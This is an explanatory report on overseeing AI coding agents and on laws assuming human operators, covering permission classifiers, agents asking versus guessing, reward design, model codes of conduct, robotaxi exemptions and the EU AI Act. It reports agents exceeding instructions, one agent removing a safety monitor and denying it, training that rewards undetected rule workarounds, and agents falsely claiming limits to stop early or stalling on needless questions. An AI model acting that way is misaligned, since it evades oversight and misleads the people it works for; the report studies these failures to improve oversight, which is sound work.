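Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the group asked to approve or reject every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. People were judging whether they liked an action as well as whether they had authorised it.

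A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the one between the first two groups.

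In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the timing of prompts with a model that chooses the points in a long task where checking should save the most time. In an experiment with 48 people, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

A simplified version of the trade-off shows how the spacing changes as agents improve. Let c be the time one check takes, q the chance of an error at each step and r the time needed to redo a step. If the user checks every k steps, an error wastes about k/2 steps on average before the user finds it. The expected cost per step is therefore

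c/k + qrk/2,

which is lowest when k = √(2c/qr). With a 20-second check, ten seconds to redo a step and a 5% error rate, the user should check about every nine steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval is about 28 steps. An agent that is ten times as reliable therefore needs a check only about a third as often.

The formula assumes that the user can redo a bad step. If the step deletes a database with no backup, finding the error nine steps later won't recover the data. Checks on irreversible actions have to come before the action, however reliable the agent usually is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging such actions, reviewing plans, and redirecting agents mid-task among the alternatives to approving every step.

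### When the check resembles the agent

A serious objection to automated checks is that they may fail where the agent does. Claude Code's agent and classifier are both language models from the same company, so they could share a false belief about what a command does. A human reviewer, even a tired one, would bring a different background.

Anthropic answers that the classifier is not given the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. A version that was given only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

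Withholding the agent's arguments does not help if both models lack the same knowledge. The overlap in Anthropic's experiment suggests that an inattentive person would not fill many of those gaps either. Sometimes the command doesn't contain enough information for any reader to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. Depending on a file in the project, the command may delete only temporary files or all of the source code.

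According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review at permission prompts contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 reports the approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the command.

Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what happens. A separate model reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep them. If the model rejects them, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

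The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with Claude Code's auto mode, and in 6.9% when the paper's system replaced the classifier. Both setups used the same OpenAI model as the judge and an agent from another company, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. But because the judge was the same, the improvement must have come from what the judge could see and how the system used it.

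The report also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% when the report showed it the effects. The report did not make up for poor judgement, though. A weaker judge that had it still let harm through in a third of the dangerous tasks.

A trial run answers the objection well where commands have hidden effects, because the evidence comes from running the command and does not depend on what either model believes. But a trial run can't undo sending a message, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. A program may also behave differently the second time it runs.

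### What is left for a person to oversee

In auto mode, a person no longer reviews most individual commands. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. But developers rarely watch agents work, according to *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about a tool for approving plans.

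Limits set beforehand demand the least of users, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Engineers at Nuro, for example, use their settings to block recursive deletion, so the classifier never has to evaluate it. Auto mode also never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

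Plans let people apply what they know about their own intentions before the agent starts. But *Waypoint* notes that approving a plan doesn't show that anyone read it carefully. Some developers also assumed that the agent had followed the plan, so they reviewed less of the code.

Users also keep hard-to-reverse decisions for themselves. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Hard-to-reverse decisions are fewer than ordinary permission prompts, and each is worth more time.

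People are not reliably good at the last task, judging the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

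A clearer record of the agent's work may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

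Tests that can fail visibly are therefore a better use of effort than another summary for the reviewer. Someone still has to decide what the tests should cover, which requires knowing what the software is for.

Someone also has to oversee the classifier. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session records since mid-May 2026 contained a blocked action, so the company's staff have a manageable set to check for false alarms. There is no similar list of actions the classifier should have blocked but didn't. An organisation can look for these in finished work and incident reports, or test the classifier with planted commands, as Anthropic's vendor tested people.

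## Training one model to ask and to act alone

A permission mode controls which actions a coding agent may take, but not what the agent should do when a request leaves something out. The same model may work in the afternoon with a developer who can answer its questions within seconds, and at night on a scheduled job, where a question may hold up the work until morning.

### One vague request, by day and by night

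Suppose a developer writes, "Remove the inactive customers from the database." The request doesn't define "inactive", which could mean no purchase for a year or no login for 90 days. It also leaves unclear whether to delete the records or hide them from staff. Researchers call such a request underspecified because it lacks information that even an expert would need to do the job properly.

If the developer is at the keyboard, the model should ask. When it runs alone at night, the best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The model can pick a name for the log file and mention the choice in its final message. It can hide the customers who count as inactive under both definitions, since the developer can easily bring them back. If the job requires permanent deletion, the model should stop and leave its question for the morning.

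Some simple arithmetic shows how one request can call for different choices. Let q be the chance that the model guesses correctly. Score a correct result as 1, an unfinished job as 0 and a wrong result as −w. A guess is then worth, on average,

q − w(1 − q).

A question that gets an answer leads to a correct result but costs the user some attention, c, so it is worth 1 − c. With q = 0.7, w = 1 and c = 0.1, the guess is worth 0.4 and the question 0.9, so the model should ask. At night the question is worth 0, the same as stopping, so the model should guess. But if a mistake is three times as bad (w = 3), the guess is worth −0.2 and the model should stop. (These numbers are invented.)

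### How training can teach guessing or stalling

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One way to score an attempt is to run the project's tests on the finished code. If a pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a wrong guess scores the same as stopping, so guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right. If the training tasks also have no user to answer questions, asking doesn't improve the score, and a model trained this way may not ask even when somebody is there.

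If a wrong result instead loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when q is greater than w/(1 + w), which is 50% for w = 1 and 75% for w = 3. But the scoring has to detect the wrong guess, and a test that only checks whether the code runs won't catch a wrong definition of "inactive".

Rewarding questions can make a model ask too many. If every question earns a bonus, the model can increase its reward by asking more questions, even about things it could have looked up. In an overnight job, with no one there to answer, such a model would stall at its first needless question.

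### Coding agents with and without a user

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much worse agents perform when a request is vague and how much of that loss they recover by asking questions. The study started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, all of which human reviewers had judged clear enough to work from. A language model then rewrote each one as a short summary that described the general problem but left out details such as error messages and code.

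Six models attempted the tasks under three conditions: the full report with no user to ask, the summary with no user, and the summary with a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had the full report and answered only from what it had been given. When the simulated user was available, the prompt required the agent to ask questions. The projects' own tests determined whether each fix worked.

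All six models solved more tasks when they could question the user, up to 74% more than with the summary alone. But none fully made up for the missing details. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Sonnet 4 also took more steps with a user, averaging 75 compared with 65 without one.

A real user would probably help less than the simulated one, which was always available and knew which files needed changing. The summaries were also vaguer than most unclear reports people actually write, so the agents had more to gain from asking.

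Sometimes a guess was good enough. In a task about how a program interprets two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder had no user to ask. It drew on its knowledge of internet and programming standards, correctly assumed that the existing cutoff was wrong, and changed it. A model that often guesses correctly is useful when no one is available to answer questions, but scoring by tests alone rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded one.

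### Knowing when to ask

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. They used neutral, moderate or strong wording in the prompt to encourage questions. A good agent would ask about the summaries and work from the full reports without asking.

| Model and wording | Didn't ask about a vague task | Asked about a clear task |
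|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Deepseek-v2, neutral | 31% | 30% |
| Deepseek-v2, strong | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any wording | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions improved Sonnet 4 on both measures but made Deepseek-v2 ask less. Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen never asked, though it could when a revised prompt for the first experiment required a first phase of questions.

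Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are vague. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 3.5 with moderate wording would ask questions on about 18 of the vague tasks and 19 of the clear ones. These questions would be a nuisance during the day, but at night they would hold up about 37 tasks, about half of them unnecessarily. Sonnet 4 with strong wording would hold up about 16 vague tasks and two clear ones, and would guess on the other four vague ones.

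These models are old, and the improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 suggests that newer ones would do better, but the problem still existed in October 2026. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let a model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Another method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but it asks many unnecessary questions.

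*CONTRA* keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. With at most five questions allowed, it beat ClarifyGPT and two methods that leave the decision to the model, for all four coding agents tested. The main score, F1, is high only if an agent asks most of the necessary questions and few others.

Reading the code before asking can also make an agent's questions more useful. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task and Qwen averaged six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Llama often asked questions that were too general for the simulated user to answer, such as whether there were any workarounds. An agent working alone also has to read the code first, so training for one mode may help with the other.

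### Scoring the whole conversation

A question makes no immediate progress on a task, so training that scores each reply by itself tends to undervalue questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and estimates how well those continuations serve the user's goal. The method then trains the model to prefer replies that lead to better conversations.

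Suppose the job in the earlier request about inactive customers succeeds in nine out of ten simulated conversations that begin with a question, and in seven out of ten that begin with a guess. The question would receive a reward of about 0.9 and the guess 0.7. A needless question would not raise the reward, because the method rewards the outcome.

This works for supervised mode because the simulated user replies. To prepare the same model for overnight jobs, the trainers would also have to simulate conversations in which nobody replies, and give the model some sign of which kind of conversation it was in. Otherwise it might learn to expect an answer to every question.

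Researchers have since tried to make questions more efficient. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions in software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify ambiguous instructions, found that agents which asked one question after another were inefficient. It recommends penalising excessive turns during training, so that a model asks for everything it needs at once. This would especially help users who are about to leave the agent to work alone.

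### Asking before the user leaves

Putting all the questions at the start can ease the conflict. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents this way on new software projects. The agent reads the client's materials and asks a simulated client about anything unclear or missing, including how people will run the software and what it should produce. A third AI system checks each answer before the agent receives it. The agent decides when it has asked enough, then has to build the software without further guidance. It receives one score for how well it understood the requirements and another for whether the software passes acceptance tests.

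A developer could use the same routine before going home, spending ten minutes on the agent's questions and then leaving it to work unsupervised overnight. The questions can't cover everything, though. The agent might discover at 2 a.m. that half of the inactive customers have unpaid invoices, which nobody would have thought to discuss beforehand.

Agents also ask questions for reasons other than missing information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines how a person and coding agents worked together to speed up kernels, which are small programs that do heavy computation. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The agent also claimed 126 times in its messages that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible.

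The person contributed mainly by refusing to stop there. The researchers traced six turning points in the records. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question, either to direct the agent to a different part of the problem or to reject a limit it had claimed. No large improvement came after a message that gave the agent information it lacked.

This differs from *Ambig-SWE*, where the agent did better because of the information the user gave it, but the tasks also differed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had deliberately removed information from theirs, whereas anyone optimising a kernel already knows that the goal is speed. Six turning points are a small sample, but they suggest that rewarding every kind of question would be a mistake, because the agent used many of its questions to invite the person to let it finish early.

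Software did part of the person's job. An automatic check called a stop hook sent the agent back to work 59 times when it tried to finish. The hook would work just as well at night, but it couldn't provide ideas about where to look next.

### Telling the model which mode it is in

A program that runs an agent can usually detect whether a scheduled job or a person at a terminal started it, but the model receives only the information the program passes on. In *Ambig-SWE*, the prompt for the first experiment said that the user had hidden details and instructed the agent to interact no more than three times. For an unattended run, the prompt could instead instruct the agent to list its assumptions and stop before any irreversible step. Permission settings would still control which actions the agent could take, but it can't learn from them how to describe an assumption clearly.

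OpenAI's Codex runs both interactively and unattended, and the company's general guidance for its models supports both asking and acting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, favoured clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* called for agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. Both approaches apply to the request about inactive customers, so whoever sets up the overnight job needs to state which one to use.

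OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version warns against following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful when something unexpected happens. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), because that replaces the person's judgment with the model's own.

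Several of the new rules apply directly to overnight work. A model must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). If a user asks an agent to remove inactive customers and it takes "inactive" to mean "no purchase for a year," it should therefore report that definition as its own assumption. It also needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies. A request to remove customers probably doesn't permit it to shut down the shop's website to do it.

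In the August version, no instruction could override this rule on side effects. OpenAI later let users override it, so the owner of a nightly job can accept a particular side effect in advance. Mowshowitz regretted the change.

One of OpenAI's examples gives guidance that is much easier to follow when the user is present. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI recommends asking whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, rather than ordering the cake immediately or flatly refusing. An agent placing a grocery order at 3 a.m., while the user is asleep, can't ask. It could leave the cake in the basket without paying, but the example doesn't cover what to do when the user is unavailable. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that many of the new examples have such obvious answers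 that they teach little about hard cases.

### Microsoft's rule on failing

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, with human control as its main theme (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it in an interview as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The company asked for feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*) and intends the code to guide models from 2027.

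Under Microsoft's draft code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Suppose the agent working on the customer database can't delete records with its own account but finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. It must leave the records alone and report that it couldn't finish. OpenAI's revised guidance should lead to the same result, since it prohibits models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

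Microsoft's rule specifies what an agent should do when something is forbidden, but it is less helpful when the instructions are incomplete. For example, an agent that has permission to delete inactive records but no definition of "inactive" does not break any rule by guessing. OpenAI's guidance on inference and side effects addresses that case more directly, though it leaves more to the model's judgment.

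A rule like Microsoft's also has to survive training. Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for admitting failure, and loses w if the scoring catches it using a forbidden workaround. If the workaround always succeeds and the scoring catches a share s of them, a workaround is worth

(1 − s) − sw,

which is less than 0 only when s is greater than 1/(1 + w). With w = 3, the scoring must catch more than a quarter of workarounds, or the training will favour them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so nobody can say how well its models will follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

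### When the model misjudges who is there

A model that wrongly assumes someone is present may stop to ask a trivial question and lose a night's work waiting for an answer. It may also take a risk because it expects a person to check the next step. If it wrongly assumes that it is alone, it may guess at something the user could have told it in five seconds.

In the earlier scores, a guess was worth 0.4, an answered question 0.9 and an unanswered one 0. If r is the chance that somebody will answer, asking is worth 0.9r on average, which is more than 0.4 when r is above about 44%. The model should therefore ask even if it is slightly more likely that nobody will answer.

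A model can often ask a question and keep working while it waits for an answer. Waymo's cars do this when they send a question to a remote agent and keep driving. A coding agent could likewise ask which customers count as inactive, then prepare a list for each of two possible definitions and test the code on a copy of the database. If the developer doesn't answer overnight, they can pick one of the lists in the morning. This approach helps least when the rest of the work depends on the answer.

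A model might also mistake a real job for a test and conclude that its actions have no real consequences. OpenAI's revised Model Spec says a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason is that tests measure a model's safety properly only if it behaves the same way in training, evaluation and use. Mowshowitz found it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must be real as well.

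The rule allows a model to ask fewer questions at night. A model can reasonably adapt to whether anyone is available to answer, but it shouldn't change what it considers permitted based on whether anyone is watching. The Model Spec also requires models to accept monitoring and to stop when an authorised person tells them to. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed shortly before publishing the revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That failure had nothing to do with when to ask a question, and better information about who was present might not have prevented it.

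### Is the switch nearly free?

The UH-60MX helicopter carries its cockpit on every flight, but a few sentences in a prompt can switch a model between asking and acting alone. Supporting both modes therefore adds almost nothing to each run. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 support this argument, since changing the prompt made it ask more often when it needed to and less often when it didn't.

A comparison between Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder also supports it, though only weakly, because the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Qwen behaved much like a model built only for unattended work, asking questions only when its instructions required it. It performed about as well as Sonnet 4 on the standard, fully specified version of the tasks, so Sonnet 4's ability to ask did not obviously hurt its performance when there was nothing to ask about.

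Changing modes with a prompt is easy, but it may not work reliably. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested six models with three prompt wordings, and only two of the 18 combinations distinguished vague tasks from clear ones more than 80% of the time. The best wording for one model was the worst for another. A company that relies on prompts to change modes therefore has to test each new model in both modes. If the switch fails, the model may guess when the user wanted it to ask, or waste a night waiting for an answer when the user wanted it to work alone.

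None of the experiments described here compares a dual-mode model with two specialised ones, so they don't directly test whether the dual-mode model does worse. For a proper comparison, researchers would take three copies of the same model and train one to work with a user, one to work alone and one to do both, with the same amount of training for each. They would then compare the third copy with each specialist in that specialist's own mode, and also see what happened when the prompt gave the wrong mode.

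Even if the specialized models did better, their advantage might be small enough to ignore. Storing a second model is cheap compared with building a second helicopter, but the company would have to test and update both models. It would also have to transfer work between them when the developer left in the middle of a task.

### Who answers the question

During an interactive session, the developer oversees the agent partly by answering its questions. If the agent asks everything at the start, as in *SWE-Clar*, that oversight ends before the agent starts building, and the tests have to catch whatever the questions missed. If an overnight job starts without any questions, the developer can review the agent's assumptions in the morning, but only if the agent wrote them down.

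## Laws that assume a human operator

The people who design or buy a system usually decide whether to keep a role for a person, but sometimes the law decides for them. American safety standards require a car to have a driver's equipment even if nobody will ever drive it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, even those that handle too many cases for anyone to follow. (Congress did the opposite when it barred a crew option on one class of Navy ship.)

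### Standards written around a driver's seat

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The government doesn't approve a new car before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate if it doubts that the car meets the standards.

Some of the standards set a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, while others prescribe how a person achieves it. Standard No. 135 states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A car without a pedal fails that requirement however quickly it stops.

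Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals and two rows of seats that face each other. In its petition to NHTSA, Zoox named eight standards that the vehicle could not fully meet, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Defrosting, wiping and washing the windscreen | Someone has to see the road through it |
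| 108 | Lamps | Turning the steering wheel back cancels the turn signal |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Someone looks in the mirrors |
| 135 | Brakes | Someone presses a pedal |
| 205 | Glass | Someone needs a clear view of the road |
| 201 and 208 | Protecting people in a crash | Someone needs a sun visor, with warning labels on it |

Most of Nos. 201 and 208 protects passengers as well as drivers, so Zoox asked for relief from only parts of them.

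### Zoox's exemption

NHTSA can temporarily exempt a vehicle on any of four grounds. Zoox used one of them, arguing that full compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA must also find that an exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, and it can attach conditions.

Zoox first certified the vehicle itself, in 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. It later received an exemption for demonstrations, the first that NHTSA had given to American-built vehicles under that programme. In August 2025 it applied for the commercial exemption, and NHTSA announced its approval eleven months later. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA (2026). General Motors' Cruise had also sought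 an exemption, for its Origin shuttle, but never received one, according to InsideEVs.

As conditions of the approval, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It can't sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides.

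Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said that Zoox's systems exceed the performance the waived standards require, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving works properly. No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. Just before the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke, a problem a brake pedal would not have helped with because there would have been no driver to press it.

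### Tesla's claim to need no exemption

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard. The company began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

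Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build Cybercabs by the millions, and an exemption would limit production, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. The brake pedal requirement seems to apply to driverless cars, although one could argue that a rule about how a driver brakes has no bearing on them. Zoox gave its missing brake pedal as an example of why it could not certify compliance, and NHTSA is writing a new rule to remove the pedal requirement for such cars, which would hardly be necessary if the requirement did not apply to them. Until that work is finished, the agency says, "existing standards remain in force".

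The agency sent Tesla 21 requests and required it to answer them under oath. It asked, among other things, whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them might break a rule against disabling required safety equipment, according to Rivers. Tesla responded by the extended deadline of 30 October. The public version of its answer is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential, so outsiders can't judge its legal argument.

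### A robotaxi that keeps its wheel

Waymo's current robotaxis have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need a federal exemption or have to meet the conditions attached to Zoox's, even though their passengers depend on software just as much. For example, about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, which Zoox's exemption would forbid.

Keeping the steering wheel also lets Waymo grow without a federal limit. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox vehicles a year. That is four times what Zoox's federal exemption allows.

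Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's controls add $3,000 to the cost of each car and that each car earns $10,000 in its first year. A company that wants N cars pays 3,000N to fit the controls. If it leaves them out, it can run only 2,500 cars and loses 10,000(N − 2,500) in earnings. Above about 3,570 cars, the company does better to fit the controls, even though nobody will use them on an ordinary trip. The example ignores the months a company may wait for an exemption, which would strengthen the case for controls, and any extra passengers that a roomier cabin attracts, which would weaken it.

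The controls have some use in testing. Waymo can put a trained specialist at the wheel, as it planned to do after suspending its freeway rides. Zoox would have to test with a different vehicle or rely on remote staff.

### The rules in late 2026

NHTSA is changing the standards so that cars without manual controls won't need individual exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed removing the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. These vehicles would have to stop within the same distance, but under a different test procedure. Cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

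By the end of July, NHTSA had also proposed changes to the standards for gear shifting, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and tyre labels. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it had announced plans to revise the standards for controls and displays, lamps, mirrors, stability control, and sun visors and their labels. That list covers every standard in Zoox's exemption except the one for glass. In September the agency hoped to finish the changes "in the coming months".

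The July package also lets NHTSA apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. If Tesla had to apply for one, the Cybercabs it has already built might still qualify, though the production limit would remain.

Standards for the driving itself will take longer. Federal rules currently cover a driver's mirrors in more detail than how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA is backing a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for driving standards, and Morrison expects the first of these standards by the end of the Trump administration.

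### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act focuses on what a person can do about a system and leaves most decisions about equipment to the maker. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships mostly to separate EU safety laws. Ordinary coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, but an organisation that builds an agent to sift job applications has to comply with Article 14.

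Suppose an employer uses such a system to rank 2,000 applicants and reject 1,800 of them. Article 14(4) lists what the system must let the person overseeing it do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the article on their websites.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The system must help the recruiter interpret its scores correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The recruiter must be able to ignore or reverse any rejection. The system must also have a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

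The company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, must build in these abilities or specify measures for the employer to take. The employer, called the deployer, must assign competent people to the job. If a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI system can count as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). An employer therefore can't avoid its duties under the EU AI Act by having a recruiter approve the system's rejections of job applicants.

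The duties for stand-alone systems, such as the one in this example, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

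### What would count as effective oversight

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many mistakes a person must catch or how much time they must have to catch them. The Commission has promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk, and aren't binding. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a practical guide, the *Human oversight guideline*, for use until European standards are ready. It isn't binding either.

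The most specific document is a draft European standard on human oversight, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework*. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. It also covers how quickly a person must react, what to do when live intervention is technically infeasible, and how to test for automation bias. Public consultation closed on 7 October, according to DIN. A separate standard on quality management has been applicable since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

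A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Without a standard for oversight, each company has to work out for itself what "effective" oversight means.

The difference between the categories can be large in practice. In five hours, the recruiter could check all 1,800 rejections for ten seconds each, or a random sample of 100 for three minutes each. If 5% of the rejections are wrong and the recruiter recognises half of the wrong ones in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is about 92%, enough to show that something may be wrong. The sample misses most of the 90 people who were wrongly rejected, so it helps them only if the employer then investigates and reverses other decisions. However, checking every file for ten seconds may not help many of them either.

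### Oversight in name only

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. It also found that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the human in charge without fixing the algorithm.

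The evidence for the first problem is strong. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human reviewers stopped fewer than one in seven. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also considers many common assumptions about human monitoring too optimistic (EDPS, *TechDispatch 2/2025*, 2025). Green's second problem is harder to measure because it depends on what an agency would have done without the policy. The agency might have dropped the algorithm or used it without a reviewer.

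In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

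The recruiter could end up in the same position. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer can show that a trained person approved the decision, without mentioning that this person had ten seconds to decide. The Act places its duties on organisations, which gives the recruiter some protection but doesn't stop an employer from blaming its own staff.

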